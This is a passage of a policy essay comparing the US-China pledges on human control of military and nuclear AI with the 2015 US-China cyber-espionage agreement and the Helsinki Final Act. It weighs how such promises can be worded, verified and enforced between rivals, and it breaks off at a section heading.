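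At the same meeting, Biden condemned Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure and raised human rights and China's support for Russia's defence industry. Xi complained about export controls. Neither leader made the nuclear statement conditional on these disputes, so Lima is a clear case of rivals keeping AI governance separate from their other disagreements. It was also an easy case, because the statement required no visible concession from either country.

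### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described the second pledge on CNBC the day after the presidents met, AsiaOne reported. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for "super intelligence"). He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later in the interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

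The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less detailed. In it, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents the statement as Xi's advice rather than as an agreement between the two men. Xi had used much the same phrase about AI in general in his July speech.

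Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described and left it out of a short readout. Or he may have repeated his usual line, which Bessent then took as a military commitment. Published wording would settle the matter, but nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### What the wording would allow

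In a nuclear launch, satellites and radars detect something, software and analysts judge what it is, advisers present options, a leader chooses, and officers check the order and fire. "The decision" in the Lima pledge most naturally means the leader's choice. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and the president has a few minutes to respond. On that reading, the president still controls the decision, even if the report is false and nobody has time to check it.

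France and Britain have committed themselves to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which covers warning of an attack as well as the decision itself. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 contains nearly the same wording. Both commitments are broader than the one the United States later made with China in Lima.

It is also unclear when a human has to decide. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. If someone activated it in a crisis, its sensors then registered nuclear explosions, and the high command stopped responding, a small crew in a bunker could order the launch. Even a version without the crew would arguably comply with the Lima pledge, if activating the system in advance counts as the decision.

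Bessent's wording raises more problems because it covers conventional war, where armed forces already use a lot of automation. Involvement is a weaker standard than control, since an officer who approves every target on a screen without reading the details is still involved. "Major" has no agreed meaning. The attacker may consider a strike on one radar station minor, while the country that owns the radar sees it as the start of a war. The table applies each of Bessent's three formulations to four kinds of system.

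| System | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | Not "autonomous for major military actions" | No major operation "launched" without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggests targets and an officer approves each one | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A ship's gun fires by itself at an incoming missile | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as involvement | Allowed, if self-defence is not "major" | Allowed |
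| A commander sends out drones that pick their own targets | Forbidden, unless sending them counts as involvement | Forbidden if the attack is "major" | Allowed |
| An AI agent starts a cyberattack on a power grid by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden if a cyberattack can be "major" | Forbidden if a cyberattack is a "military operation" |

Warships have carried guns like the one in the second row, such as the American Phalanx, for decades. Neither navy is likely to give them up, so the first formulation is probably too strict for either government to mean literally. The third permits almost everything militaries are now developing, as long as a person gives the order to start. That includes the drone swarms that the Chinese army wants DeepSeek's models to coordinate.

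A more useful pledge would name the specific acts that require human approval. For example, the two governments could promise that an identified officer will approve each attack on a crewed ship, a crewed aircraft or another country's territory. This pledge would restrict the swarms but not the defensive guns, so it would also be much harder to negotiate.

### Attempts at a wider norm

The United States tried to set a norm for many countries before it agreed on one with China. In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of practices. Governments that endorse it promise to review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their working lives, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended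 ways. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first draft included the broad pledge to keep humans in control of informing and executing nuclear decisions, but American officials had dropped it by November 2023, when the first group of states joined.

First China and then the United States stopped endorsing the pledges made at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. About 60 governments, including both powers, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed, but neither the United States nor China did.

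China's refusal in Seoul came only two months before Lima. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position, he declined to speak for the Chinese and said only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had a year earlier. Beijing may not have needed to change its position, because the Seoul text used the broad formula and the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself.

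The United States voted for a United Nations resolution on military AI in 2024, but in November 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar one. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, counts 166 votes in favour in the disarmament committee, while Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, count 163. The 2025 resolution called for little more than further efforts by states and a three-day exchange of views. American diplomats objected that it might lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American troops. The exchange took place in Geneva in June 2026 without the United States, and Russia opposed any binding measure there, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

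In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system through which leaders receive warnings and send nuclear orders. It also urged nuclear powers to publish doctrines explaining how they will ensure this. The text takes note of the Lima statement, and of the French and British one, as examples. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, France and Britain, three of the four governments whose promises the text cites, voted against it, as did Russia, Israel and North Korea. China, the fourth, did not vote against it.

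Washington, Paris and London have all promised not to let machines launch missiles, and these votes don't show that they want otherwise. The votes do suggest that governments will say more about human control in their own statements than they will accept from a UN majority. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

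The pattern continued within days of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, when UN talks on weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves ended in a compromise that left open whether any future rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Supporters had wanted binding rules soon but got more talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Bessent's pledge is compatible with the American position in these talks, because a government can intend to keep humans involved and still refuse to let others define what that means. But the refusal makes it harder to believe that the United States wants a precise rule.

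### What a promise can do without inspectors

Ordinary inspections cannot verify that states are keeping these pledges. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but to tell whether software or an officer makes a judgment, they would need to see code and procedures that no nuclear power will show to a rival. A pledge could still change behaviour in three ways.

A pledge to keep humans in control could guide the planners in each military who write the requirements for the next missile-warning system, years before it enters service. They can design the system around a human decision if their leaders have said there must be one, but only if the pledge reaches them as an instruction. The Lima sentence is short enough to copy into a manual. A planner following Bessent's three formulations would have to guess which one applied to a drone swarm.

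A pledge also helps officials who are already cautious. An American officer or member of Congress who opposes automating part of the launch process can cite the president's promise to China. Chinese officials would have to make the argument inside the party and the army, where outsiders can't see whether anyone does.

Finally, a public promise can make a breach more damaging to the violator, because the other side can accuse it of breaking its word, but only if someone discovers the breach. An automatic retaliation system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, which gives its owner a reason to reveal it, yet the Soviet Union kept its own such system, Perimeter, secret.

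The sceptical view is that both sides promised what they intended to do anyway. Leaders rarely want to give up the power to start a nuclear war, and the Chinese Communist Party, which insists on absolute command of the army, has even less reason to. Sullivan's remark about imminent risk supports this view. So does the fact that General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, said a few weeks before Lima that the military must never let AI make nuclear decisions.

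If that is right, a rival learns very little from the signature. Suppose American analysts were already 95% sure that China would keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Suppose a sincere China would certainly make the pledge, and an insincere one would make it 80% of the time because doing so has no downside. The pledge would raise the analysts' confidence from 95% to just under 96%. A refusal would be alarming on these numbers, but in practice governments refuse for other reasons, as France and Britain did when they voted against a text that cited their own promise.

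The sceptics are probably right about 2024, but a pledge that was easy to make then can become hard to keep. If missiles get faster, or AI-guided attacks leave less time to respond, some officers will argue that only a machine can react quickly enough. Their opponents can then cite a pledge made in calmer times. Sullivan's case for Lima rests on this kind of long-term value, which can't be tested until someone is tempted to break the pledge.

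### What the two militaries have done since

Most of the evidence on nuclear weapons concerns what leaders say. In December 2024 Congress passed a defence act stating that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Lawmakers had been drafting the act before the Lima statement, so it shows that the pledge matched American policy, not that the pledge changed it. Trump's administration has not publicly withdrawn from the statement and, if Bessent is right, has gone further. That is modest evidence that the norm can survive a change of party in Washington.

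Meanwhile, the conditions that make automation tempting have worsened. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 and that China's arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads. The Pentagon reports that China is building the ability to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land. That posture gives Chinese leaders only minutes to decide and makes them depend more on whatever system interprets the warning. The Lima pledge focuses on the final decision and doesn't cover this dependence.

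On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher traces the sentence to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, and 52 days later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date or agenda. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). It is hard to give the sentence much credit for the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 2022.

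Conventional war provides a better test, because the Lima statement also called for "prudent and responsible" military AI, and the United States has since used AI in a war. Klare reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Over those 24 hours, one officer approving every target would have had about 86 seconds for each, while 100 officers dividing the targets among themselves could have spent 2.4 hours on each. Whether a human was meaningfully in control depends on staffing and procedures that the Pentagon has not published.

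One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, and Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. If officers approved the strike, it would satisfy all three of Bessent's formulations, so a pledge of human involvement would not have prevented it.

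China has fought no comparable war, so there is less evidence about its conduct. Its purchases of AI for drone swarms show an interest in weapons that act faster than people can supervise them, but they don't show whether officers will approve each attack. Even an observer with access to both militaries could not say today whether either country was keeping the Shenzhen pledge, because the two governments have not settled what would break it. The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber-espionage also had no inspectors, but victims of hacking could at least count the break-ins.

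## The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber-espionage

In September 2015, President Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Unlike the later pledges on human control, this one concerned acts that leave evidence on the victims' computers. Private security firms had been counting Chinese break-ins for more than two years by then, so researchers can compare what Chinese hackers did before and after the promise.

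### The pressure before the agreement

Chinese hackers had been taking secrets from American companies for years. *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief by Segal and Laskai, cites an independent commission's estimate that intellectual property theft cost the US economy more than $300 billion a year, with China responsible for 50 to 80% of it. The brief adds that the effect of hacking on American competitiveness is hard to measure. In February 2013, the security firm Mandiant published evidence that much of the hacking came from Unit 61398 of the Chinese army.

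In May 2014 the United States charged five officers of that unit with hacking, the first such charges against another state's personnel. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, the 31 counts covered the hacking of five companies and a trade union between 2006 and 2014. One officer allegedly stole designs for nuclear plant pipes from Westinghouse while the company was building four nuclear plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state company. Another allegedly stole SolarWorld's production cost data and its lawyers' messages about a trade case against Chinese solar manufacturers.

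The officers were never likely to stand trial. Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. At that point, a sceptic could fairly have said that Washington had lost a dialogue with China and gained nothing from the charges.

The next measure, *Executive Order 13694* (Obama, 2015), authorised the Treasury in April 2015 to freeze the American assets of foreigners who stole trade secrets by hacking on a scale that threatened the country's security or economy. The order also covered companies that knowingly used the stolen secrets, which put Chinese firms with business in the United States at risk of sanctions. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), the Treasury had drafted sanctions by September, but the White House held them back, hoping the threat would be enough.

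Xi was about to make his first state visit to Washington, and sanctions would have spoiled it. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate. Hackett (2015) reported in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* that, after an all-night meeting, the administration shelved the sanctions but kept them available.

### What the presidents agreed

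The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) states that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Whether a theft broke the pledge therefore depended on its purpose. Stealing a jet engine design to help a Chinese manufacturer win customers would break it, but stealing the same design to help the air force would not. The pledge also did not cover ordinary espionage against governments, such as the theft of 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management.

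The agreement suited Washington, which said it spied for security and never for its companies. Few other countries recognised this distinction, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). China accepted the distinction anyway, and soon made similar promises to Britain and in the G20.

The two governments also agreed to help investigate malicious activity from their territory, hold ministerial talks twice a year and open a hotline. The hotline was working by August 2016, according to Segal in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. That took eleven months, so the lack of news about the AI incident channel two months after its announcement is not unusual.

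At their joint press conference on September 25, 2015, Obama and Xi aired other disputes without making the pledge against commercial cyber-espionage depend on them (Obama and Xi 2015). Obama criticised China's treatment of journalists, lawyers and churches, and Xi asked for looser export controls on civilian technology. Washington had threatened sanctions to get the pledge, but the sanctions were for the same hacking that the pledge forbade. It had therefore applied pressure without tying the pledge to other disputes, which people who favour negotiating each issue separately can accept.

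### What FireEye counted

The best data come from FireEye, an American security company that had bought Mandiant. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, these groups broke into 262 networks, 182 belonging to American organisations and 80 to organisations in 25 other countries.

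FireEye charted the number of intrusions active in each month. Segal and MIT Technology Review give four points on that chart:

| Month | Active intrusions | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 |
| September 2013 | Just over 70, the peak | Eight months before the indictment |
| Start of September 2015 | 10 | Weeks before the agreement |
| May 2016 | Under 10 | Eight months after the agreement |

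Intrusions had therefore fallen by about six sevenths from their peak before the presidents made their promise. FireEye dates the start of the serious decline to mid-2014, more than a year earlier. It also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, and thought Beijing might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. FireEye concluded that the agreement was one point in a change that had been going on for years.

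Intrusions continued after the agreement. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In some cases they only installed hidden access for later use. In others the purpose was ambiguous. One group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to steal them. FireEye says it can typically tell traditional espionage from corporate theft by the target and the data taken. But navigation software can guide both missiles and delivery vans, so FireEye finds it hard to tell the purpose without seeing how the thief uses the data.

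The figures have other weaknesses. FireEye sees mainly its own customers' networks, and it was unsure how far the Chinese government directed each group. The monthly count measures intrusions in progress rather than new ones. With 262 intrusions in 40 months, hackers started fewer than seven a month on average, so many of the 70 in progress at the peak must have lasted for months. Part of the fall may come from companies finding and removing old intruders after the publicity of 2013.

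Still, the decline is probably real. FireEye profited from fear of Chinese hackers, so it had no reason to invent a decline. In August 2016, when the company announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity. The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also said publicly that they were seeing fewer attacks.

### The return of commercial theft

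In late 2018, Segal and Laskai wrote that a "three-year hiatus" had ended. CrowdStrike, FireEye, Symantec and other security companies had reported new Chinese attacks on American firms over the previous year. In November 2017, prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese cybersecurity company, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, a maker of satellite-positioning technology, for commercial advantage.

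In November 2018 a reporter asked Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, whether China was violating the agreement. "We think they are," Joyce replied, according to the South China Morning Post. He also said that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015 and that compliance was not black and white.

A month later, the United States charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of a hacking group known as APT10. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said they worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. They allegedly broke into companies that store and process data for other businesses, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. According to SecurityWeek, Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said it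 also violated China's promises to Britain and the G20.

No court had tested these allegations. But the victims included companies in banking, mining, car making and packaging, and stealing from a packaging company has no obvious military purpose. On this evidence, China most likely reduced commercial theft a great deal for two or three years and then allowed some of it to resume.

### Why the intrusions fell

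Four explanations compete, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge | Commercial theft falls after September 2015, while spying on governments continues | Most of the fall came earlier |
| Indictments and the threat of sanctions | Hacking of American firms falls after May 2014 and again in summer 2015 | Both falls happened |
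| Army reform and the anti-corruption drive | Army units cut back whatever Washington does, and other agencies carry on | The army cut back, and later charges pointed to the civilian service |
| Better concealment | Detected intrusions fall, but investigators later find hidden ones from the quiet years | Prosecutors traced APT10's intrusions over more than a decade, into 2018 |

The decline in intrusions started before the pledge, so the pledge cannot explain it. The pledge might explain why intrusions stayed low until 2017, though the other explanations can account for that too. Daniel McWhorter of FireEye told MIT Technology Review that China had already changed direction, which made the agreement acceptable to it.

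American pressure fits the timing better. Officials told the Washington Post that the Chinese army had scaled back commercial theft after the indictments and had not substantially resumed it, according to Roll Call's *Chinese Military Reduced American Hacks American After Indictments* (2015). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) dates the sharpest drop to the summer of 2015, when the United States was preparing sanctions. Security companies saw Chinese hackers shift to targets in Russia, Japan, South Korea and other countries that had not threatened sanctions. Much of that was political and military spying, though, so it isn't clear that the same thieves had moved on to safer targets.

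James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the internal politics of China's army, the PLA, best explained the fall in hacking. Some of Unit 61398's hacking may have been private business. Prosecutors alleged that a state-owned company had hired the unit to build a secret database on the steel industry. Xi was punishing officers for this kind of sideline and wanted the army to concentrate on preparing for war. Lewis told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it was "trying to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption". The anti-corruption drive began early enough to explain the fall, but Xi did not put the army's cyber units under a new command until the last day of 2015, after most of the fall had happened.

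Concealment is the hardest explanation to rule out, because nobody can count undetected intrusions, but a rough calculation limits how much of the decline it can explain. The number of detected intrusions is the true number multiplied by the share that defenders detect. If the true number had stayed the same while detections fell from 70 to 10, that share would have had to fall to a seventh of its former level within two years. If the share had only halved, the true number would still have fallen by about 71%.

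A fall to a seventh is unlikely but not absurd, since the army's hackers were famously careless. Some logged in to their personal Facebook accounts through the system they used for attacks. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have planned all along to move the work to better hackers in the Ministry of State Security, with a lull during the handover. Recorded Future (2023), another security company, later found that Chinese state hackers had become much stealthier. It attributed the change to military restructuring and to public exposure by Western governments and researchers, so exposure may have led China to hide its hacking as well as to stop it.

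The evidence best supports the view that American pressure and army reform together reduced Chinese commercial cyber-espionage, and that concealment made the fall look larger than it was. The pledge mattered mainly as a way to settle the dispute. It allowed Xi's visit to go ahead undisturbed and gave Obama a reason not to impose sanctions. It also gave Britain and the United States a specific promise to cite when they later accused China.

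Segal and Laskai's other explanation for the return of theft is that China was reacting to the trade war. In 2015, China could avoid sanctions by restraining its hackers. By 2018, Washington had imposed tariffs, restricted Chinese investment and shut out Chinese telecommunications companies, for reasons that went well beyond hacking. It also linked the two issues by demanding an end to the hacking before it would ease the trade war. Chinese officials may have decided that keeping the promise no longer protected them from anything. If so, a threat meant to enforce one pledge loses its force when the same penalties are imposed over other disputes, which is a practical argument for handling disputes on separate tracks.

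### What carries over to pledges about AI

The 2015 agreement needed no inspectors because each victim had its own evidence and a reason to look for it. Some AI pledges would work the same way. If the two governments promised to keep their AI agents out of each other's power grids, the grid operators could look for intruders and security firms could count them. Breaking a promise not to copy the other country's models by distillation would also leave traces, since the developer can search its logs for suspicious patterns of questions.

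Many other uses of AI have no outside victim with logs to search. Breaking the pledges on human control would leave no such victim, and neither would breaking a promise to test models before using them internally. Large training runs are an intermediate case, because outsiders may be able to detect the computing sites that the runs need.

Even cyberattacks may become harder to count. FireEye identified Chinese groups partly by their working hours and the language settings in their software, but an AI agent can work all night and write in any language. Investigators would have to rely more on which servers the agent used and what it was looking for, and a government could more easily deny that the agent was its own.

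The wording of the 2015 agreement is a poor model for an AI pledge because it depends on intent. A pledge that banned "offensive" hacking but allowed "defensive" research would raise the same problem as the stolen navigation files, because an agent does much the same work whether it finds a flaw to fix it or to exploit it. This is another reason for a pledge to name specific acts.

The promise not to "knowingly support" theft also did not cover hackers acting on their own. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama agreed this was reasonable. Most frontier models belong to companies, so either government could say the same about a runaway AI agent. The duty to help investigate attacks from one's own territory would be worth copying in an AI agreement, because it applies whether or not the government was involved.

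FireEye's data were useful because they started in February 2013. If its analysts had started counting on the day of the agreement, they would have seen a low and stable number of intrusions and might have credited the pledge. Nobody can make the same comparison for the incident channel unless security firms are already counting the AI agents they find in other people's networks, and keep their definition the same after the governments agree on one.

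## Arms control and human rights in the Cold War: the Helsinki Final Act

The Cold War is the longest case of rivals negotiating over a shared danger while one criticized how the other treated its people. The United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements on nuclear missiles in 1972, 1979 and 1987. Over the same period they argued about dissidents, censorship and emigration, and Washington tried two approaches. It signed a European declaration, the Helsinki Final Act, and then publicly pressed Moscow to honor the human rights commitments in it. It also passed a law, the Jackson-Vanik amendment, withholding trade benefits from communist countries that would not let people leave.

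### The bargain at Helsinki

The leaders of 35 states, including the United States, Canada and almost every country in Europe, signed the Final Act on 1 August 1975. It was not a treaty, and it set no penalties. As Fry (1993), in *The Helsinki Process*, explains, the delegates sorted their proposals into "baskets":

1. Basket I, on security, contains ten principles for relations between states. It also commits governments to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops.
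2. Basket II covers trade, science, technology and the environment.
3. Basket III covers human contacts, information, culture and education. Its subjects include divided families, marriages between citizens of different countries, and working conditions for journalists.

Moscow had proposed a European security conference as early as 1954. Above all, it wanted other governments to accept the postwar borders in central and eastern Europe. It also wanted Western trade and technology for its allies, within a framework it could supervise.

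Linkage helped to bring the conference about. NATO refused to attend until the two sides had settled access to Berlin and the relationship between the two Germanys, which they did by the end of 1972. These demands, like the conference, concerned the security of central Europe, and Moscow badly wanted the conference to take place.

The West then accepted that Europe's frontiers were inviolable, though states could still change them peacefully and by agreement. Soviet negotiators soon gave way on human contacts. John Maresca, one of the American negotiators, believes that junior Western diplomats wore them down by arguing over adjectives, and that Soviet leaders expected Western governments to forget the results. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger also expected little to come of them. According to *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (Pap,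 2025), he joked that the Soviets could write Basket III "in Swahili" for all the difference it would make.

Two of the ten principles in the CSCE's *Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975) are in tension. Principle VI forbids intervention in another state's internal affairs, while Principle VII requires respect for human rights and confirms "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". Moscow could answer any complaint under Principle VII by citing Principle VI, but it could not claim that Principle VI took precedence, because all ten principles apply equally.

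### How the human-rights text came to matter

The Eastern press printed many copies of the Final Act, and millions of people learned what their governments had signed. In May 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to document Soviet violations. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, about 300 citizens formed Charter 77. In Poland, a workers' committee took up civil rights and later helped found the independent trade union Solidarity.

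These groups had no power over their own governments, so they worked through foreign ones. They documented individual cases, such as a separated family or an imprisoned believer, and got the reports to the West. In June 1976, the US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, over the objections of President Gerald Ford's White House. Western diplomats could then raise the cases at the review conferences that the Final Act required, where Soviet delegates had to hear them.

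The arrests began before the first conference. Soviet police arrested Orlov in early 1977, and he later received seven years in a labour camp. The Moscow group had published 19 reports by the time of his arrest. Czechoslovak police arrested the playwright Václav Havel and other spokesmen for Charter 77.

At the Belgrade conference, which opened that October, the American delegate Arthur Goldberg named persecuted activists and the governments responsible. His Soviet counterpart cited Principle VI and threatened to break up the meeting. The Soviets also attacked American racism and unemployment. Fry thinks this counterattack strengthened the process, because in making it the Soviets accepted that governments could judge each other's records. It also had some effect in Washington, where President Jimmy Carter ordered a review of alleged political prisoners in the United States before the next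 conference.

The delegates at Belgrade considered more than 90 proposals and adopted none. The concluding document left out human rights but scheduled another conference, in Madrid in 1980. The head of the Swiss delegation called Belgrade 1% success and 99% failure. West European diplomats feared for the quieter gains they had made, such as getting ethnic minorities out of the East. One senior American negotiator thought Goldberg could have defended the same principles in a less damaging style.

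Governments would release individuals to avoid embarrassing publicity, but they kept jailing people who organised others. Shortly before the Belgrade conference, Czechoslovakia resolved 13 of 20 outstanding American cases involving separated children, and monthly Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose from about 1,150 to 1,800. But as the Madrid conference approached, Soviet police made more than 150 arrests of activists in six months.

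### Credit for the end of communist rule

Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the norms in the Final Act contributed directly to the fall of communism in the Soviet bloc. He says they changed the agenda between East and West and gave opposition groups a common platform. The historian Sarah Snyder gives more weight to the people who used the text. She finds that activism became more effective as the movement won supporters who would raise the issue of compliance in high-level diplomacy, according to Bloed's (2023) review of her book, *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*.

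Sceptics credit other causes. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, for example, attribute the Soviet retreat mainly to economic decline and the growing cost of competing with the West. The timing supports the sceptics' view. By 1982, seven years after Moscow signed the Final Act, security services had crushed organised dissent in most of the bloc, and conditions improved only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985.

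Albania, the only communist state in Europe that refused to join the process, offers a rough comparison. Its communists also lost power, in 1992, so a communist regime could fall without signing the Final Act. However, Albania's regime fell last, after its neighbours had set an example. Pap reports that its leaders stayed out partly because they thought their stability depended on isolation, so at least one communist government took the danger of Basket III seriously.

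Douglas Selvage, drawing on the archives of the Eastern security services, combines the two explanations. Police could destroy the monitoring groups at home but not their supporters abroad, who kept lobbying. Communist governments also needed Western economic help and arms agreements, which limited how far they could go in suppressing the groups. Selvage calls the process "transformation by linkage".

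His phrase fits poorly with citing Helsinki as a pure case of separate tracks. Human rights and European military security were parts of one negotiation, and NATO used that link at Belgrade, where it refused a working group on military confidence-building unless there was equal progress on human rights. Another historian, Oliver Bange, argues that Gorbachev's government later made concessions on human rights to get what it wanted on military security. The Final Act probably did not cause the Soviet crisis, but it influenced what reformers and dissidents demanded once the crisis came.

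### Linkage by law: the Jackson-Vanik amendment

In August 1972, the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants for the schooling they had received. *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005) reports that this "diploma tax" could reach the equivalent of tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews who wanted to go to Israel or the United States. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with a bill to deny normal tariff rates and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. It became part of the Trade Act of 1974, which took effect in January 1975. A president could waive the restrictions each year after receiving assurances about emigration.

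The threat worked quickly. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, worried that the tax would hurt trade with the United States, and in March 1973 the Politburo discussed whether to repeal it or apply it selectively, according to The Forward. Soviet officials stopped collecting the tax long before the bill became law.

The Soviet government rejected the Jackson-Vanik amendment's condition on emigration as interference, and with it the whole trade deal. But Freedman's *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* points to another amendment, which capped American credits at $300 million over four years when Moscow had hoped for up to $40 billion. With so little money on offer, Moscow might have rejected the deal even without the condition on emigration.

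The totals below count Soviet Jews and the relatives who left with them. They are sums of the figures for each destination in *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (Tolts, 2019). Other counts differ somewhat, partly because some officials counted visas and others counted arrivals.

| Year | Emigrants | Year | Emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | 1981 | 9,500 |
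| 1971 | 13,050 | 1982 | 2,700 |
| 1972 | 31,650 | 1983 | 1,300 |
| 1973 | 34,800 | 1984 | 850 |
| 1974 | 20,600 | 1985 | 1,150 |
| 1975 | 13,200 | 1986 | 900 |
| 1976 | 14,300 | 1987 | 8,200 |
| 1977 | 16,800 | 1988 | 19,000 |
| 1978 | 28,900 | 1989 | 69,500 |
| 1979 | 51,400 | 1990 | 200,200 |
| 1980 | 21,500 | 1991 | 191,000 |

Critics of linkage say the Jackson–Vanik amendment backfired, because Soviet emigration fell 62% between 1973 and 1975. Freedman defends the law on the grounds that emigration rose sharply whenever Moscow wanted trade, in 1978–79 and again in 1989–91.

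Monthly figures in a declassified paper from the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *USSR* folder on Jewish emigration weaken the critics' case. Emigration fell from 3,100 in December 1973 to 1,600 in February 1974, and about two thirds of the two-year decline came before the law took effect. Moscow may have been reacting to the House of Representatives, which had passed the amendment in December 1973. The October 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours may also have discouraged people from moving there.

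The same paper reports that ethnic German emigration from the Soviet Union rose by 43% in 1974, while Jewish emigration fell by 42%. Moscow was therefore not reducing emigration for everyone. West Germany had signed a treaty with Moscow in 1970 and had no law like Jackson-Vanik, so the comparison slightly supports quiet diplomacy. However, the war in the Middle East affected only Jewish emigration, which makes the comparison less reliable.

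Freedman's reading has problems too. Moscow let out a record number of Jews in 1979 and still got no waiver. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* cites researchers who concluded that Soviet leaders had decided to cut the numbers that summer, months before the invasion of Afghanistan ruined relations. The first waiver came on 12 December 1990, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Approving the Extension of Nondiscriminatory Treatment* (1991). By then, Gorbachev was opening the borders to everyone. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Trade With the Soviet Union* (1991) reports that emigration by all Soviet citizens rose from 2,000 in 1986 to more than 370,000 in 1990.

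The threat of the law therefore probably ended the diploma tax, but the yearly figures can't show whether the law itself got anyone out. The tax was a single measure that Moscow could drop without giving up much, in time to save a deal it wanted. Free emigration was a much larger demand, and for almost 16 years Moscow had no evidence that partly meeting it would bring any reward.

### Whether arms control survived

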